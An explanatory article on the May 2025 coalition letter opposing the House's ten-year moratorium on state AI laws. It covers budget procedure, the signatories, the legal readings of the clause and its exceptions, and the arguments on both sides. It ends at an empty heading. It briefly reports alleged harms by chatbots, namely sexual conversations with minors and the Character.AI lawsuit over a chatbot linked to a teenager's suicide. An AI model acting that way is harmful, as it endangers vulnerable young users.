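# The May 2025 Coalition Letter Against a Ten-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws

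## The House moratorium and the groups that opposed it

On 19 May 2025 the American advocacy group Demand Progress and 140 other organizations sent Congress a joint letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They addressed it to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, and the other members of Congress. The groups asked lawmakers to reject Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill at the centre of President Trump's agenda. The section would have imposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate artificial intelligence, with some exceptions.

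This clause became known as the moratorium. Its supporters, among them Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. The House passed the bill three days after the letter with the moratorium still in it. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July 2025. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) interprets the removal as a clear rejection of the federal attempt.

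### Why a ban on state laws was in a budget bill

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this displacement preemption. Congress's own research staff, in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption*, separate express preemption, where a federal statute contains explicit language displacing state law, from implied preemption, where the intent to displace is implicit in the statute's structure and purpose. The moratorium was of the express kind, as Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explain. (Both favoured it. Kevin Frazier works at the University of Texas law school and Adam Thierer at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.)

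The moratorium was unusual because no federal AI rules would have replaced the state ones. Congress had done something similar on a narrower subject in 1998, barring certain state and local taxes on internet access and electronic commerce. But Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy, an editor at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that federal moratoriums are rare and have typically covered specific technologies that federal law already regulates, such as commercial drones.

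A ban like this would have struggled as an ordinary bill. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most legislation indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, and Republicans had 53 seats. Budget reconciliation avoids the 60-vote requirement. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that sets fiscal targets for named committees. The committees then propose changes in law to meet those targets, and the budget committees bundle the proposals into a bill. Senate debate on that bill is limited to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2025) counts 23 reconciliation bills that had become law since 1980. In 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee was instructed to cut the deficit by at least $880 billion over ten years, according to its staff memo, *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025).

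The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, restricts this shortcut by letting any senator object to a provision that is "extraneous" to the budget. Two of the rule's six tests threatened the moratorium. A provision fails if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or if its budgetary effect is merely incidental to some other purpose. Unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule, a successful objection removes the provision and leaves the rest of the bill intact. The House has no such rule, so the moratorium could pass there without anyone settling whether it belonged in a budget bill.

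The moratorium was the third subsection of a section whose first two gave $500 million to the Department of Commerce. Under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), the department was to spend the money by September 2035 on commercial AI, cybersecurity and replacing old business systems. Frazier and Thierer report that proponents pointed to this spending when opponents objected that the moratorium had no effect on the budget. Ben Winters, an attorney at the Consumer Federation of America, which signed the letter, expected the same defence. He suggested in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) that Republicans might argue that the government could not carry out the spending properly without limiting state regulation.

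That argument looks weak given the House text. The money went to a federal department for its own computers, no state received any of it, and nothing in the text made the spending depend on what states did. Observers mostly expected the clause to fail in the Senate. Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* judged it unlikely to meet the Senate's standard, and Gus Rossi of the Omidyar Network, a funder of public-interest technology work, told The Markup much the same. Rossi thought House Republicans were setting out a position for later AI legislation. He may be right, but this is a critic's interpretation of their motives, and the text stated no purpose for the ban.

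### Eleven days in the House

The committee published its text on Sunday 11 May and began debating it two days later. On 14 May it finished, having approved the part that contained the moratorium by 29 votes to 24, without amendment. Members had offered three amendments to that part, all Democrats, and each lost 24 to 29. (The Markup gave the vote as 30 to 24, but in the committee's own record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025), that is the tally for the health part of the bill.)

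The House Budget Committee voted down the whole bill on 16 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The committee reversed itself on the night of Sunday 18 May and sent the bill on. The letter went out the next day. The Rules Committee, which sets the terms for floor debate, cleared the bill by 8 votes to 4 on 21 May, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 1* (2025). Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to have the moratorium removed at that stage.

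The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214, with only Republicans voting in favour. Two Republicans joined 212 Democrats in voting against it and a third voted "present", according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025). With a one-vote margin, any determined Republican opponent of the moratorium could in principle have forced its removal. None did, but this is weak evidence of how many Republicans wanted it because, as IAPP observed, the bill's tax and spending measures drew far more attention.

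The House changed the clause slightly before the vote, mainly to exempt state laws that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed consultation with consumer protection groups. Several such groups had signed the letter, but IAPP's report does not name the groups consulted, so it is unclear whether the signatories influenced the changes.

### What states had done by May 2025

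CNN's report on the letter gave three examples of the laws at stake. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024. It required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems, in hiring and other important decisions. Earlier in 2025, New Jersey had created civil and criminal penalties for distributing misleading deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. A bill still before the Ohio legislature would require watermarks on AI-generated content and outlaw using deepfakes for identity fraud.

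Counts of state AI laws differed. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* gives 99 for 2024 and another 61 by mid-May 2025. The Markup, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index, put the 2024 figure above 130. The sources presumably define an AI law differently, and courts would have faced the same question of definition under the moratorium. Estimates of pending bills varied more. The Transparency Coalition, a signatory of the letter, counted nearly 600 across 45 states in 2025, while Frazier and Thierer wrote of more than 1,000 in the first five months of the year, including some federal bills.

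The moratorium would have affected California more than any other state. The Markup reported that it would have blocked enforcement of more than 20 laws the state had enacted the year before and threatened another 30 bills. Congress, by comparison, had considered over 220 AI bills in 2024 and passed four. It had since passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump was due to sign on the day of the letter. The act prohibits sharing sexually explicit images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent.

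### Demand Progress and its co-signatories

David Segal, then a Rhode Island state legislator, and the technologist Aaron Swartz founded Demand Progress in late 2010. Their first campaign opposed the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill that critics regarded as internet censorship and that never became law. Demand Progress says it then campaigned against government surveillance and for net neutrality, and widened its focus from internet freedom to corporate power in general. It gave information to the House investigation of competition at Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. On an older page, the group claims nearly a million affiliated activists and says it works by assembling large coalitions across political lines. The largest donor named on that page for 2022 was the Omidyar Network, which gave $445,000. Rossi's comments on the moratorium therefore came from an organization that had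 funded the letter's drafters.

The campaign's public language was consistent with this history. Emily Peterson-Cassin, Demand Progress' corporate power director, called the clause "a dangerous giveaway to Big Tech CEOs" in the press release that accompanied the letter, *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). Alan Butler, who headed the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), explained its decision to sign by calling the ban a "gift to Big Tech" (EPIC, 2025).

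CNN received the letter before its release, and Duffy, in *House Republicans want to stop states from regulating AI*, counted 141 signatories. The published list does have 141 entries, but only if Demand Progress is one of them. The press release's "more than 140 organizations" besides Demand Progress is therefore one too many. The entries fall roughly into these groups, some of which overlap:

| Kind | Examples from the list |
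|---|---|
| Unions and tech workers' groups | Service Employees International Union, National Nurses United, Alphabet Workers Union, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice |
| Civil rights | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, UnidosUS, Southern Poverty Law Center |
| Consumer protection and finance | Consumer Federation of America, Public Citizen, Center for Responsible Lending |
| Privacy and technology policy | Electronic Privacy Information Center, Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla |
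| Arts | American Federation of Musicians, Dance/USA, American Composers Forum |
| Education and children | American Federation of Teachers, AASA (school superintendents), Common Sense Media |
| Environment | Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth US, 350.org |
| Academic bodies | University of Essex, Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology |
| AI safety | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI |

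About sixteen of the signatories are unions or union councils. Many represent people whose work AI might take over or supervise, such as nurses, teachers, actors and musicians. Duffy took the two tech workers' groups as a sign of how widely people shared the concern. These groups do show dissent inside Google's parent company and Amazon, both of which had lobbied against AI regulation. But because they are activist groups, their signatures are weak evidence of what most employees of those companies thought.

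AI safety, meaning the prevention of disasters caused by very capable systems, played a small part in the coalition. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI both campaign for rules on advanced AI, and one passage of the letter covers related risks from cyber attacks and biological weapons. Most of the letter concerns harms that were already happening. It is less clear why environmental groups joined, since the letter doesn't mention energy or climate. They may have joined through existing ties to Demand Progress.

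The total of 141 somewhat overstates the letter's support. Four pairs of entries are a national organization and its own branch or affiliate: the American Federation of Musicians and its Local 7; the Service Employees International Union and its California body; National Nurses United and the California Nurses Association; and the National Organization for Women and its California chapter. Counting each pair once leaves 137. A national union counts the same as a firm called 32 Branding Co. The Teamsters appear only through a single local, and two entries, the University of Essex and Fair Vote UK, are British.

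CNN also corrected its story, which at first named Cornell University as a signatory. Cornell is not on the published list. The correction does not explain the mistake, but a sentence Duffy quotes from the letter differs by two words from the published version, so CNN had probably seen an earlier draft. The error may have come from that draft.

The signatories lean well to the left. They include progressive campaign groups such as Take on Wall Street and UltraViolet, along with a fair number of professional and nonpartisan bodies, such as the school superintendents. No prominent conservative or libertarian organization signed, and neither did any major AI developer. The coalition was narrow for a group that advertises coalitions across political lines. Still, the letter was plainly written with Republican readers in mind. It cited state attorneys general from Alabama and Texas, and the first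 state it named as having considered AI legislation was Kentucky, Guthrie's state.

The signatories acknowledged that the bill contained "some provisions on which we will undoubtedly disagree with each other," but said they were united against the moratorium. Limiting the letter to that one clause made it easier to sign, and a Republican could oppose the clause while voting for the rest of the bill.

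Some Republicans already had doubts. In the week of the House vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, told a Senate hearing that her state needed its law protecting artists' voices and images from AI imitation, and that a moratorium should wait until Congress had passed its own protections. In June, Fox News published a warning that the clause could override laws in at least 12 states that require age checks or parental consent on social media. These objections overlapped with the coalition's, but Republican senators heard them from their own side.

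## The letter's arguments and what the moratorium would have blocked

*Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* begins by arguing that people will adopt AI only if they have a reason to trust it, and that holding companies accountable for the harm they cause gives them that reason. It cites the industrial revolution and the automobile as precedents, without a source for either. The car only partly supports the argument. Americans were driving tens of millions of cars before Congress provided for national safety standards in 1966, so widespread adoption did not require federal rules. But state courts had been holding carmakers liable for negligence since a 1916 New York ruling, and the moratorium would have put that kind of state liability in doubt for AI.

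The signatories then listed harms that AI was already causing and linked to a news story for each. These stories are weaker evidence than the letter's phrase "well-documented" suggests. For sexual conversations with minors, the letter links to a PCMag story about what Meta's chatbot was capable of. For chatbots encouraging minors to hurt themselves or others, it links to an NPR report on a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. No court had yet tested the allegations in that lawsuit. The only source for the claim about health-care decisions is an Axios story about biased diagnosis, and the only source for the claim that deepfakes had victimized thousands of women and girls is a CNN advice article. The harms themselves were not seriously in dispute, and Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act almost unopposed.

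The signatories argued that Congress had otherwise done little, while two-thirds of the states had considered AI laws. That fraction looks too low. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 45 states and Puerto Rico in *NCSL Opposes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Legislation* (2025), issued five days before the letter. According to Amba Kak and Sarah Myers-West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, two-thirds of states had already enacted laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography (in Hendrix, 2025, *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*). The evidence also supports the letter's claim that both parties were active. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) examined 16 enacted state laws for Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, and found that five had a Republican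 lead sponsor.

A weaker argument was that the moratorium contradicted the Trump administration's own policy. The signatories described a White House budget office memo on "high impact" AI as protecting consumers in employment, lending and education. But the memo's title begins *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, and the law firm DLA Piper describes the budget office's publications as guidance on acquiring and using AI in government. The memo set no rules for private employers or lenders, and the moratorium would have left it in force. At most, the memo shows that the administration considered such safeguards workable for its own agencies.

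Finally, the letter warned of harms ranging from higher rents to cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. Software that recommends rents to landlords easily fits the bill's definitions. State bills aimed at the most catastrophic of these harms had not become law. California's governor had vetoed one in 2024, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act was still pending, so the moratorium would have affected future laws on these harms more than existing ones.

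### The ban and its exceptions

The signatories mainly argued that the clause was a "total immunity provision". They wrote that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public".

The letter opposed the text in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), which would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. States could still have passed such laws, but the laws would have had no effect. The text defined AI systems broadly, as anything from an application to a piece of hardware that runs even partly on AI. Its definition of an automated decision system was also broad, covering any computational process, derived from AI or from older methods such as statistical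 modeling, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision.

The moratorium included a list of exceptions. States could enforce a law whose primary purpose and effect was to help people deploy AI by removing legal obstacles or streamlining procedures such as licensing and zoning. Frazier and Thierer give the example of a law that makes it easier to test AI in a particular sector.

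The most important exception concerned substantive requirements, such as rules on design, performance, data handling, documentation and civil liability. States could impose these on AI only if they came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that bound AI "in the same manner" as other systems with "comparable functions". One example of such a general law is a fraud statute, which applies whether a salesperson or a chatbot makes the false claim.

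Fees and bonds would have had to be reasonable, reflect actual costs and apply equally to AI and comparable systems. A city could presumably have charged driverless taxis for permits if it charged other taxis on the same basis.

Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, reads the exceptions as limiting the ban to rules that treat AI differently from other technology. Colorado's AI Act treats AI differently because its duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments apply only to developers and users of high-risk AI. Supporters and opponents of the moratorium agreed that it would have blocked the act.

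The moratorium would also have blocked New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Employers who screen candidates with an automated tool must get a yearly independent audit for bias, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The city requires no such audit of human recruiters, so the exception for general law would not have covered it. The bill's definition of an automated decision system repeats the city's definition of a hiring tool almost word for word.

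On Zweifel-Keegan's reading, "total immunity" is wrong, because companies would have escaped only the rules written for AI and would still have had to follow general laws. But the drafters joined the exceptions with "and". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, which did not sign the letter, argues in Hendrix's collection that a law would therefore have to meet all the conditions at once to be exempt. A civil rights statute treats AI like anything else and charges no fee, but it was not passed to promote AI, so it would not qualify. Brody (2025), a civil rights lawyer, takes the same view in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* and concludes that the clause would have blocked state civil law wherever it touched "any meaningful use of a computer".

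This reading gives the words about generally applicable law almost no effect, since hardly any general law exists mainly to promote AI. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless. But changing "and" to "or" doesn't work either because, as Brody points out, every law that charges no fee would then qualify, even Colorado's act. The drafters probably meant to spare a law if it promoted AI, or if it treated AI like other technology and charged no special fee. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that states would be free to apply consumer protection laws that do not target AI, as IAPP reported. A court might well have agreed with him, but only by departing from the wording.

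The bill also did not define "regulating". Venzke notes that a speed limit regulates cars without singling them out, and that by the same standard privacy and consumer law regulate AI. Frazier and Thierer reply that courts often presume Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly said so. They concede that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption.

The phrase "comparable functions" is harder to interpret. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports notes in the same collection that much of AI's appeal is that it can do things nothing else could, such as producing realistic deepfakes or screening thousands of job applicants automatically. If no comparable system exists, it is unclear whether a general law passes the test automatically or fails it.

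### Chilson's reply and the attorneys general

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, answered the letter in a thread on 20 May. *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025) quotes his main points. Chilson wrote that civil rights laws, privacy laws and many other safeguards would be "completely unaffected", and that tort law, under which people sue for wrongful injury, would still apply. He argued that a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would probably face civil liability in most states, and possibly criminal liability. He conceded that the moratorium might block some rules requiring companies to tell customers they are talking to an AI, but he thought legislators could save those rules by extending them to all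 similar systems, whether or not they use AI.

In Hendrix's collection, Chilson added that the bill's definition of AI was arguably broad enough to cover advanced spreadsheets. This did not worry him, because a court would ask whether a law singled out AI. Colorado's legislators had exempted spellcheckers from their act unless one becomes a substantial factor in an important decision. Chilson was glad to see the act blocked if that meant it regulated spellcheck.

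Chilson's argument about total immunity is stronger than the letter's. The signatories never mentioned the exceptions, and their example of deliberate harm is the kind of conduct that general law covers best. But Chilson's phrase "completely unaffected" goes too far. Zweifel-Keegan counts 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws and finds that most of them have provisions specific to automated decisions, which the moratorium would have suspended. Frazier and Thierer, who were on Chilson's side, also accept that states could have lost the AI-specific parts of their privacy laws.

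Saving state laws by rewriting them would have been harder than Chilson suggests. Frazier and Thierer advise a state worried about biased lending to strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the clause would have explicitly banned rules on automated decision systems, whether or not they used AI, so the state would have had to cover other ways of deciding on loans as well. In Hendrix's collection, Thierer praises the moratorium for limiting new rules on automated decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with this advice.

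Both sides cited some of the same guidance from state attorneys general. The signatories listed seven attorneys general to show that states wanted to enforce their own laws, and said the moratorium would bar them from doing so. Four of the seven links, for California, New Jersey, Oregon and Massachusetts, lead to guidance on how existing law applies to AI. Frazier, in a passage Lichfield quotes, used the California and New Jersey documents to argue that new AI laws were often unnecessary. Frazier and Thierer also quoted the Massachusetts advisory's finding that consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws already covered AI.

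The guidance fits the supporters' argument better, because it describes the general laws that the exception was meant to preserve. It would help the signatories only if a court read the "and" literally, a point they did not raise. Two of their other examples did not involve enforcing state law. Alabama's attorney general had asked Congress to ban the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices, and Pennsylvania's had asked federal authorities to restrict AI in marketing calls. The Texas example is more relevant. The state had opened investigations of Character.AI and other platforms, partly under its data privacy act, and Haykel thinks the moratorium might have covered that act's provisions on automated profiling.

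The letter's stronger answer to Chilson is that, without AI-specific rules, regulators would often find it "virtually impossible" to learn enough about a system to enforce even general law. This assumes that general law would survive the moratorium, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of total immunity. Illinois law illustrates the point. The state's Human Rights Act has long prohibited employers from discriminating by race, whatever the method. A 2024 amendment prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect or that treats zip codes as a proxy for race, and it requires them to notify employees when AI plays a part in employment decisions.

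Lichfield sees little need for a separate ban on AI-driven racial discrimination, since racial discrimination is already illegal. That reasoning does not apply to the notice. Under the moratorium, workers could still have sued over a biased program, but many would never have known that a program was involved. "Virtually impossible" overstates the problem, because regulators can demand documents and plaintiffs can obtain them once a case begins. But someone needs grounds to open a case, and disclosure rules help provide them.

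### What the House changed

House leaders revised the clause before the House voted on 22 May. The US House of Representatives' *HR 1* applied the ban to state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". A new exception preserved any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". The House also deleted the words "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system. This probably changed little, because "tool" remained and the definition of an AI model still covered software.

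The moratorium's reference to interstate commerce would mainly have protected laws on governments' own use of AI. Haykel thinks it would have spared a California law on how state agencies manage generative AI and a New Hampshire law that forbids agencies from using AI to manipulate or surveil the public. It would have protected few rules on private companies, because most commercial AI products cross state lines.

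The criminal exception addressed one of the letter's concerns. The signatories had cited a warning to Congress from attorneys general in all 50 states about AI and child sexual abuse material, and a committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes were important for enforcing the law against such material. The exception did not address the letter's concerns about hiring, health care, rents or disclosure by chatbots, where states rely mostly on civil law.

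A Virginia law of March 2025 shows how the exception would have worked. It makes it a crime to use deepfakes for fraud or defamation, and it lets the person depicted sue for damages. The committee's text put the whole law at risk because the law singles out synthetic content. The revised text would have saved the criminal part, but the right to sue remained in doubt. Oddly, the revised text would apparently also have let a state keep an AI rule by making violations a crime, which would have left companies facing harsher penalties than before.

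On 25 June, the coalition sent the Senate a new version of *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*. It kept the phrase "total immunity" and extended the complaint to companies "using" harmful technology as well as those making it. By then the phrase was wrong about the House bill, which explicitly preserved criminal liability. But the coalition was also writing about a Senate draft, and Haykel reports that the Senate's early June text had dropped the criminal exception.

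### Laws in the grey area

Haykel graded each of the 16 laws by how likely the moratorium was to void it. Haykel opposed the moratorium, but the grades are more cautious than the letter.

| Haykel's grade | State laws |
|---|---|
| Likely (6) | Colorado's AI Act; two Illinois laws on AI in employment and job interviews; Utah's AI disclosure law; two California laws on labeling AI content and disclosing training data |
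| Possible (8) | Texas's privacy act; Connecticut, New York and Utah laws protecting minors online; Maine's limits on official use of facial recognition; Wisconsin's rule on AI in political advertising; Virginia's deepfake law; Tennessee's ELVIS Act |
| Unlikely (2) | California and New Hampshire laws on state agencies' own use of AI |

Half the laws fall in the middle group, for different reasons. New York's law restricts addictive social media feeds for children. The law does not seem to have been a target, but the algorithms that select posts fit the definitions. Wisconsin could have argued that its law regulates what AI produces, not the AI itself. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Blackburn had defended in the Senate, amended an older statute on the use of a person's likeness. A court that looked at the whole statute might have found a general law, but the amendment alone singles out AI.

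It is even less clear whether the moratorium would have blocked negligence lawsuits. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. On 21 May, the day before the House vote, a federal judge let her case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025) calls the speech ruling the first of its kind.

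Negligence is one of the most general areas of law, which suggests that such a suit would have survived. Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* cites *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat's maker over a design that had allegedly encouraged reckless driving. A plaintiff could cite that case to show that ordinary apps face the same duty. The Supreme Court also held in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) that the words "a law or regulation" in a boating safety statute did not cover claims under judge-made law, although that statute had a separate clause preserving them.

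Character.AI could have pointed out that the clause listed civil liability among the requirements that states could not impose on AI alone, and argued that nothing without AI performs a function comparable to its chatbots. Brody argues that a state "enforces" its law whenever its courts decide a private suit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper opposing preemption, also warns that the ban would block civil suits by people whom AI had injured or defrauded. However, the Florida case was in federal court, and the clause barred enforcement only by states and their subdivisions.

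The mother probably had the stronger position, but the company would have gained a new defence. Brody expected courts to need five to ten years to settle the clause's scope. During a ten-year ban, that uncertainty could have protected companies from some of the claims that the exceptions were supposed to preserve.

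## The case for the moratorium and the replies to it

Most of the moratorium's supporters wanted Congress to write the rules for AI and the states to stop regulating it in the meantime. The R Street Institute had suggested such a pause in 2024, calling it a "learning period moratorium". On 3 April 2025, about five weeks before the clause appeared, Adam Thierer recommended the idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

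In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) treated the pause as a second choice. He preferred that Congress override state rules that obstructed trade in AI products, but he doubted that it could agree on a federal framework. A pause did not require that agreement. He argued that it would give small firms and open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to use, room to grow, and give legislators time to learn which problems needed regulation.

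Thierer had proposed a pause on new rules, both federal and state. The House clause also suspended state laws already in force, and it left federal agencies free to regulate. Suspending existing laws undercuts the argument about learning, because legislators need to see AI rules in operation to know which ones work. Kara Williams of EPIC and Winters made this objection in *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* (2025). Frazier and Thierer held that states could still experiment with laws that treat all technology alike. But Congress would have learned little from such laws about AI-specific measures, such as New York City's bias audits.

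Thierer's main precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which banned certain internet taxes but left states free to regulate what online companies did. The ban was initially temporary, but Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016. His other precedent, a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, restrained federal safety regulators, so it is a closer precedent for his own proposal than for the House clause. Supporters, including the International Center for Law & Economics in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, credit that law with helping companies such as SpaceX grow, though the industry might have grown anyway.

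The moratorium was unusual in barring state laws without setting federal rules in their place. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress had handled technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food. They found that it typically sets federal rules when it displaces state ones. They also cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress may bar state laws in a field only if it also regulates the private actors there, which could have exposed the moratorium to a constitutional challenge. Frazier and Thierer offer the internet tax act and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as cases where Congress removed state barriers without creating a new system of federal regulation. The tax act is an exception to the pattern, but the telecommunications example is weak because a federal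 commission already regulated that industry and continued to do so.

### A thousand bills

Two days before the House committee published its text, Frazier and Thierer (2025) calculated in *1,000 AI Bills* that the thousand AI bills introduced since January amounted to almost eight a day. Thierer's figure for all of 2024 was 743 bills.

Most bills never become law, as Frazier and Thierer acknowledged. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a New York University count of 107 state AI laws in 2024, about one for every seven bills on Thierer's list. Many of those laws required little of companies. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, 17 passed rules on AI in political advertising, and 16 set up bodies to study AI. The thousand bills included some that Frazier and Thierer liked, such as a Montana law protecting the public's right to use computing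 resources.

Supporters had a better argument that did not depend on the number of bills. The May 2025 version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly outside audit. Frazier and Thierer warned that if even a few states passed similar laws, developers would need different auditors applying different measures in each. A single large state's rules could also affect the whole country. In a letter to Senate leaders on 9 June, a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that companies want to sell one product nationally and would design it to satisfy the states with rules, so customers in states without rules would get the restricted product too.

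Fu and Phillips-Robins accept that this can happen. In 2014 Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and about half the states were considering similar measures. Congress replaced Vermont's rule with a weaker federal one less than a month after it took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins think this suggests that Congress can deal with an overreaching state when the need arises. In September 2025 they considered Colorado's AI Act an outlier and open to reasonable criticism, but saw no sign that it was becoming a national standard.

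Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, was the most useful person for the moratorium's supporters to cite. He signed Colorado's AI act in 2024 while warning that a patchwork of such laws would create "a complex compliance regime", and he asked Congress for a federal approach. Williams and Winters reply that other states' bills mostly copied Colorado's, so companies would not need a separate system for each state. Frazier and Thierer point out that the bills define basic terms such as "developer" differently. A shared template would lower the cost of complying, but each state's courts would still decide what "reasonable care" required.

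### Small firms and the companies that lobbied

More than 180 organizations signed the Chamber's letter. Nearly all were state and local chambers of commerce, with a few national trade bodies such as the Meat Institute. No AI developer signed in its own name. The signers argued that a patchwork of state laws would hurt small businesses most, because they could not afford to work out what each state required. The economic reasoning is sound, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A firm with ten employees may pay nearly as much for legal advice as a firm with a thousand.

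The letter's figures do not show how large that cost was. In a Chamber survey from September 2024, a quarter of small business owners said they were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns, and a majority worried that other states' laws would raise their costs. The survey measured worry, and it was done before Colorado's act, the broadest state AI law, had taken effect. The legal concerns could just as well have been about copyright or customer data. The coalition also cited a finding by Salesforce, which sells AI software to businesses, that 91 percent of small and medium businesses using AI expected it to raise their revenue. That finding has no bearing on regulation.

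The International Center for Law & Economics put the cost of having no uniform federal privacy law at $98 billion to $112 billion a year, and cited a study in which regulation reduced innovation by 5.4 percent. Neither figure is about state AI laws. Williams and Winters add that most such laws exempt firms below a certain revenue, number of employees or amount of data. They do not count these exemptions, and an exemption for small developers would not necessarily cover a small business that uses another company's AI to hire staff.

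Large companies also wanted the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) describes it as a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Microsoft's head of US government affairs warned of "50 conflicting approaches", and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, publicly urged Republicans to keep the clause. Most companies left the lobbying to the Chamber and to trade groups such as INCOMPAS. In June, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, circulated the committee's list of supporters, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, which included manufacturers, retailers and the conservative groups Club for Growth and Americans for Prosperity.

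Obernolte told a House hearing in May that the moratorium was meant to help small companies succeed and should not be seen as a benefit to Big Tech. But if a patchwork of state laws mainly hurt small firms, their largest competitors would have had some reason not to oppose it. Large companies' lobbying for the moratorium suggests that they expected state rules to cost them money too, or objected to the rules themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators on 8 May that complying with 50 sets of rules would slow his company down.

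The industry was divided. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June. He sympathized with the worries about a patchwork of state laws and about China, but he thought ten years was far too long given how fast AI was advancing. He argued that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He proposed a federal law requiring developers of the most capable models to publish how they test for serious risks. Anthropic already published such a policy, so the law would have required little change from it. But his objection to the moratorium doesn't depend on that proposal, and state AI laws were likely to regulate his own company.

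### Competition with China

Guthrie, the House committee's chairman, said that the United States had to "win the battle against China" and could not do so if it regulated like Europe or California. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, gave similar reasons for supporting the ban. Their argument assumes that state laws would slow American developers enough to affect the competition with China, but none of them estimated the size of that effect. Some state laws, such as those against undisclosed deepfakes in election advertising, have little effect on how quickly a company can train a better model.

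Williams and Winters mainly answered that the country should value safe innovation over speed. That is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks losing to China would itself be dangerous. Fu and Phillips-Robins reply more usefully that the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of advanced models, where the market is national and the federal government has expertise in national security. This would justify displacing state laws on developers, but not suspending state rules on software that screens tenants or job applicants.

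At the May hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, IAPP reported. But the European Union had adopted a common AI law, and the moratorium would not have created an American equivalent.

### Would state laws block a federal one?

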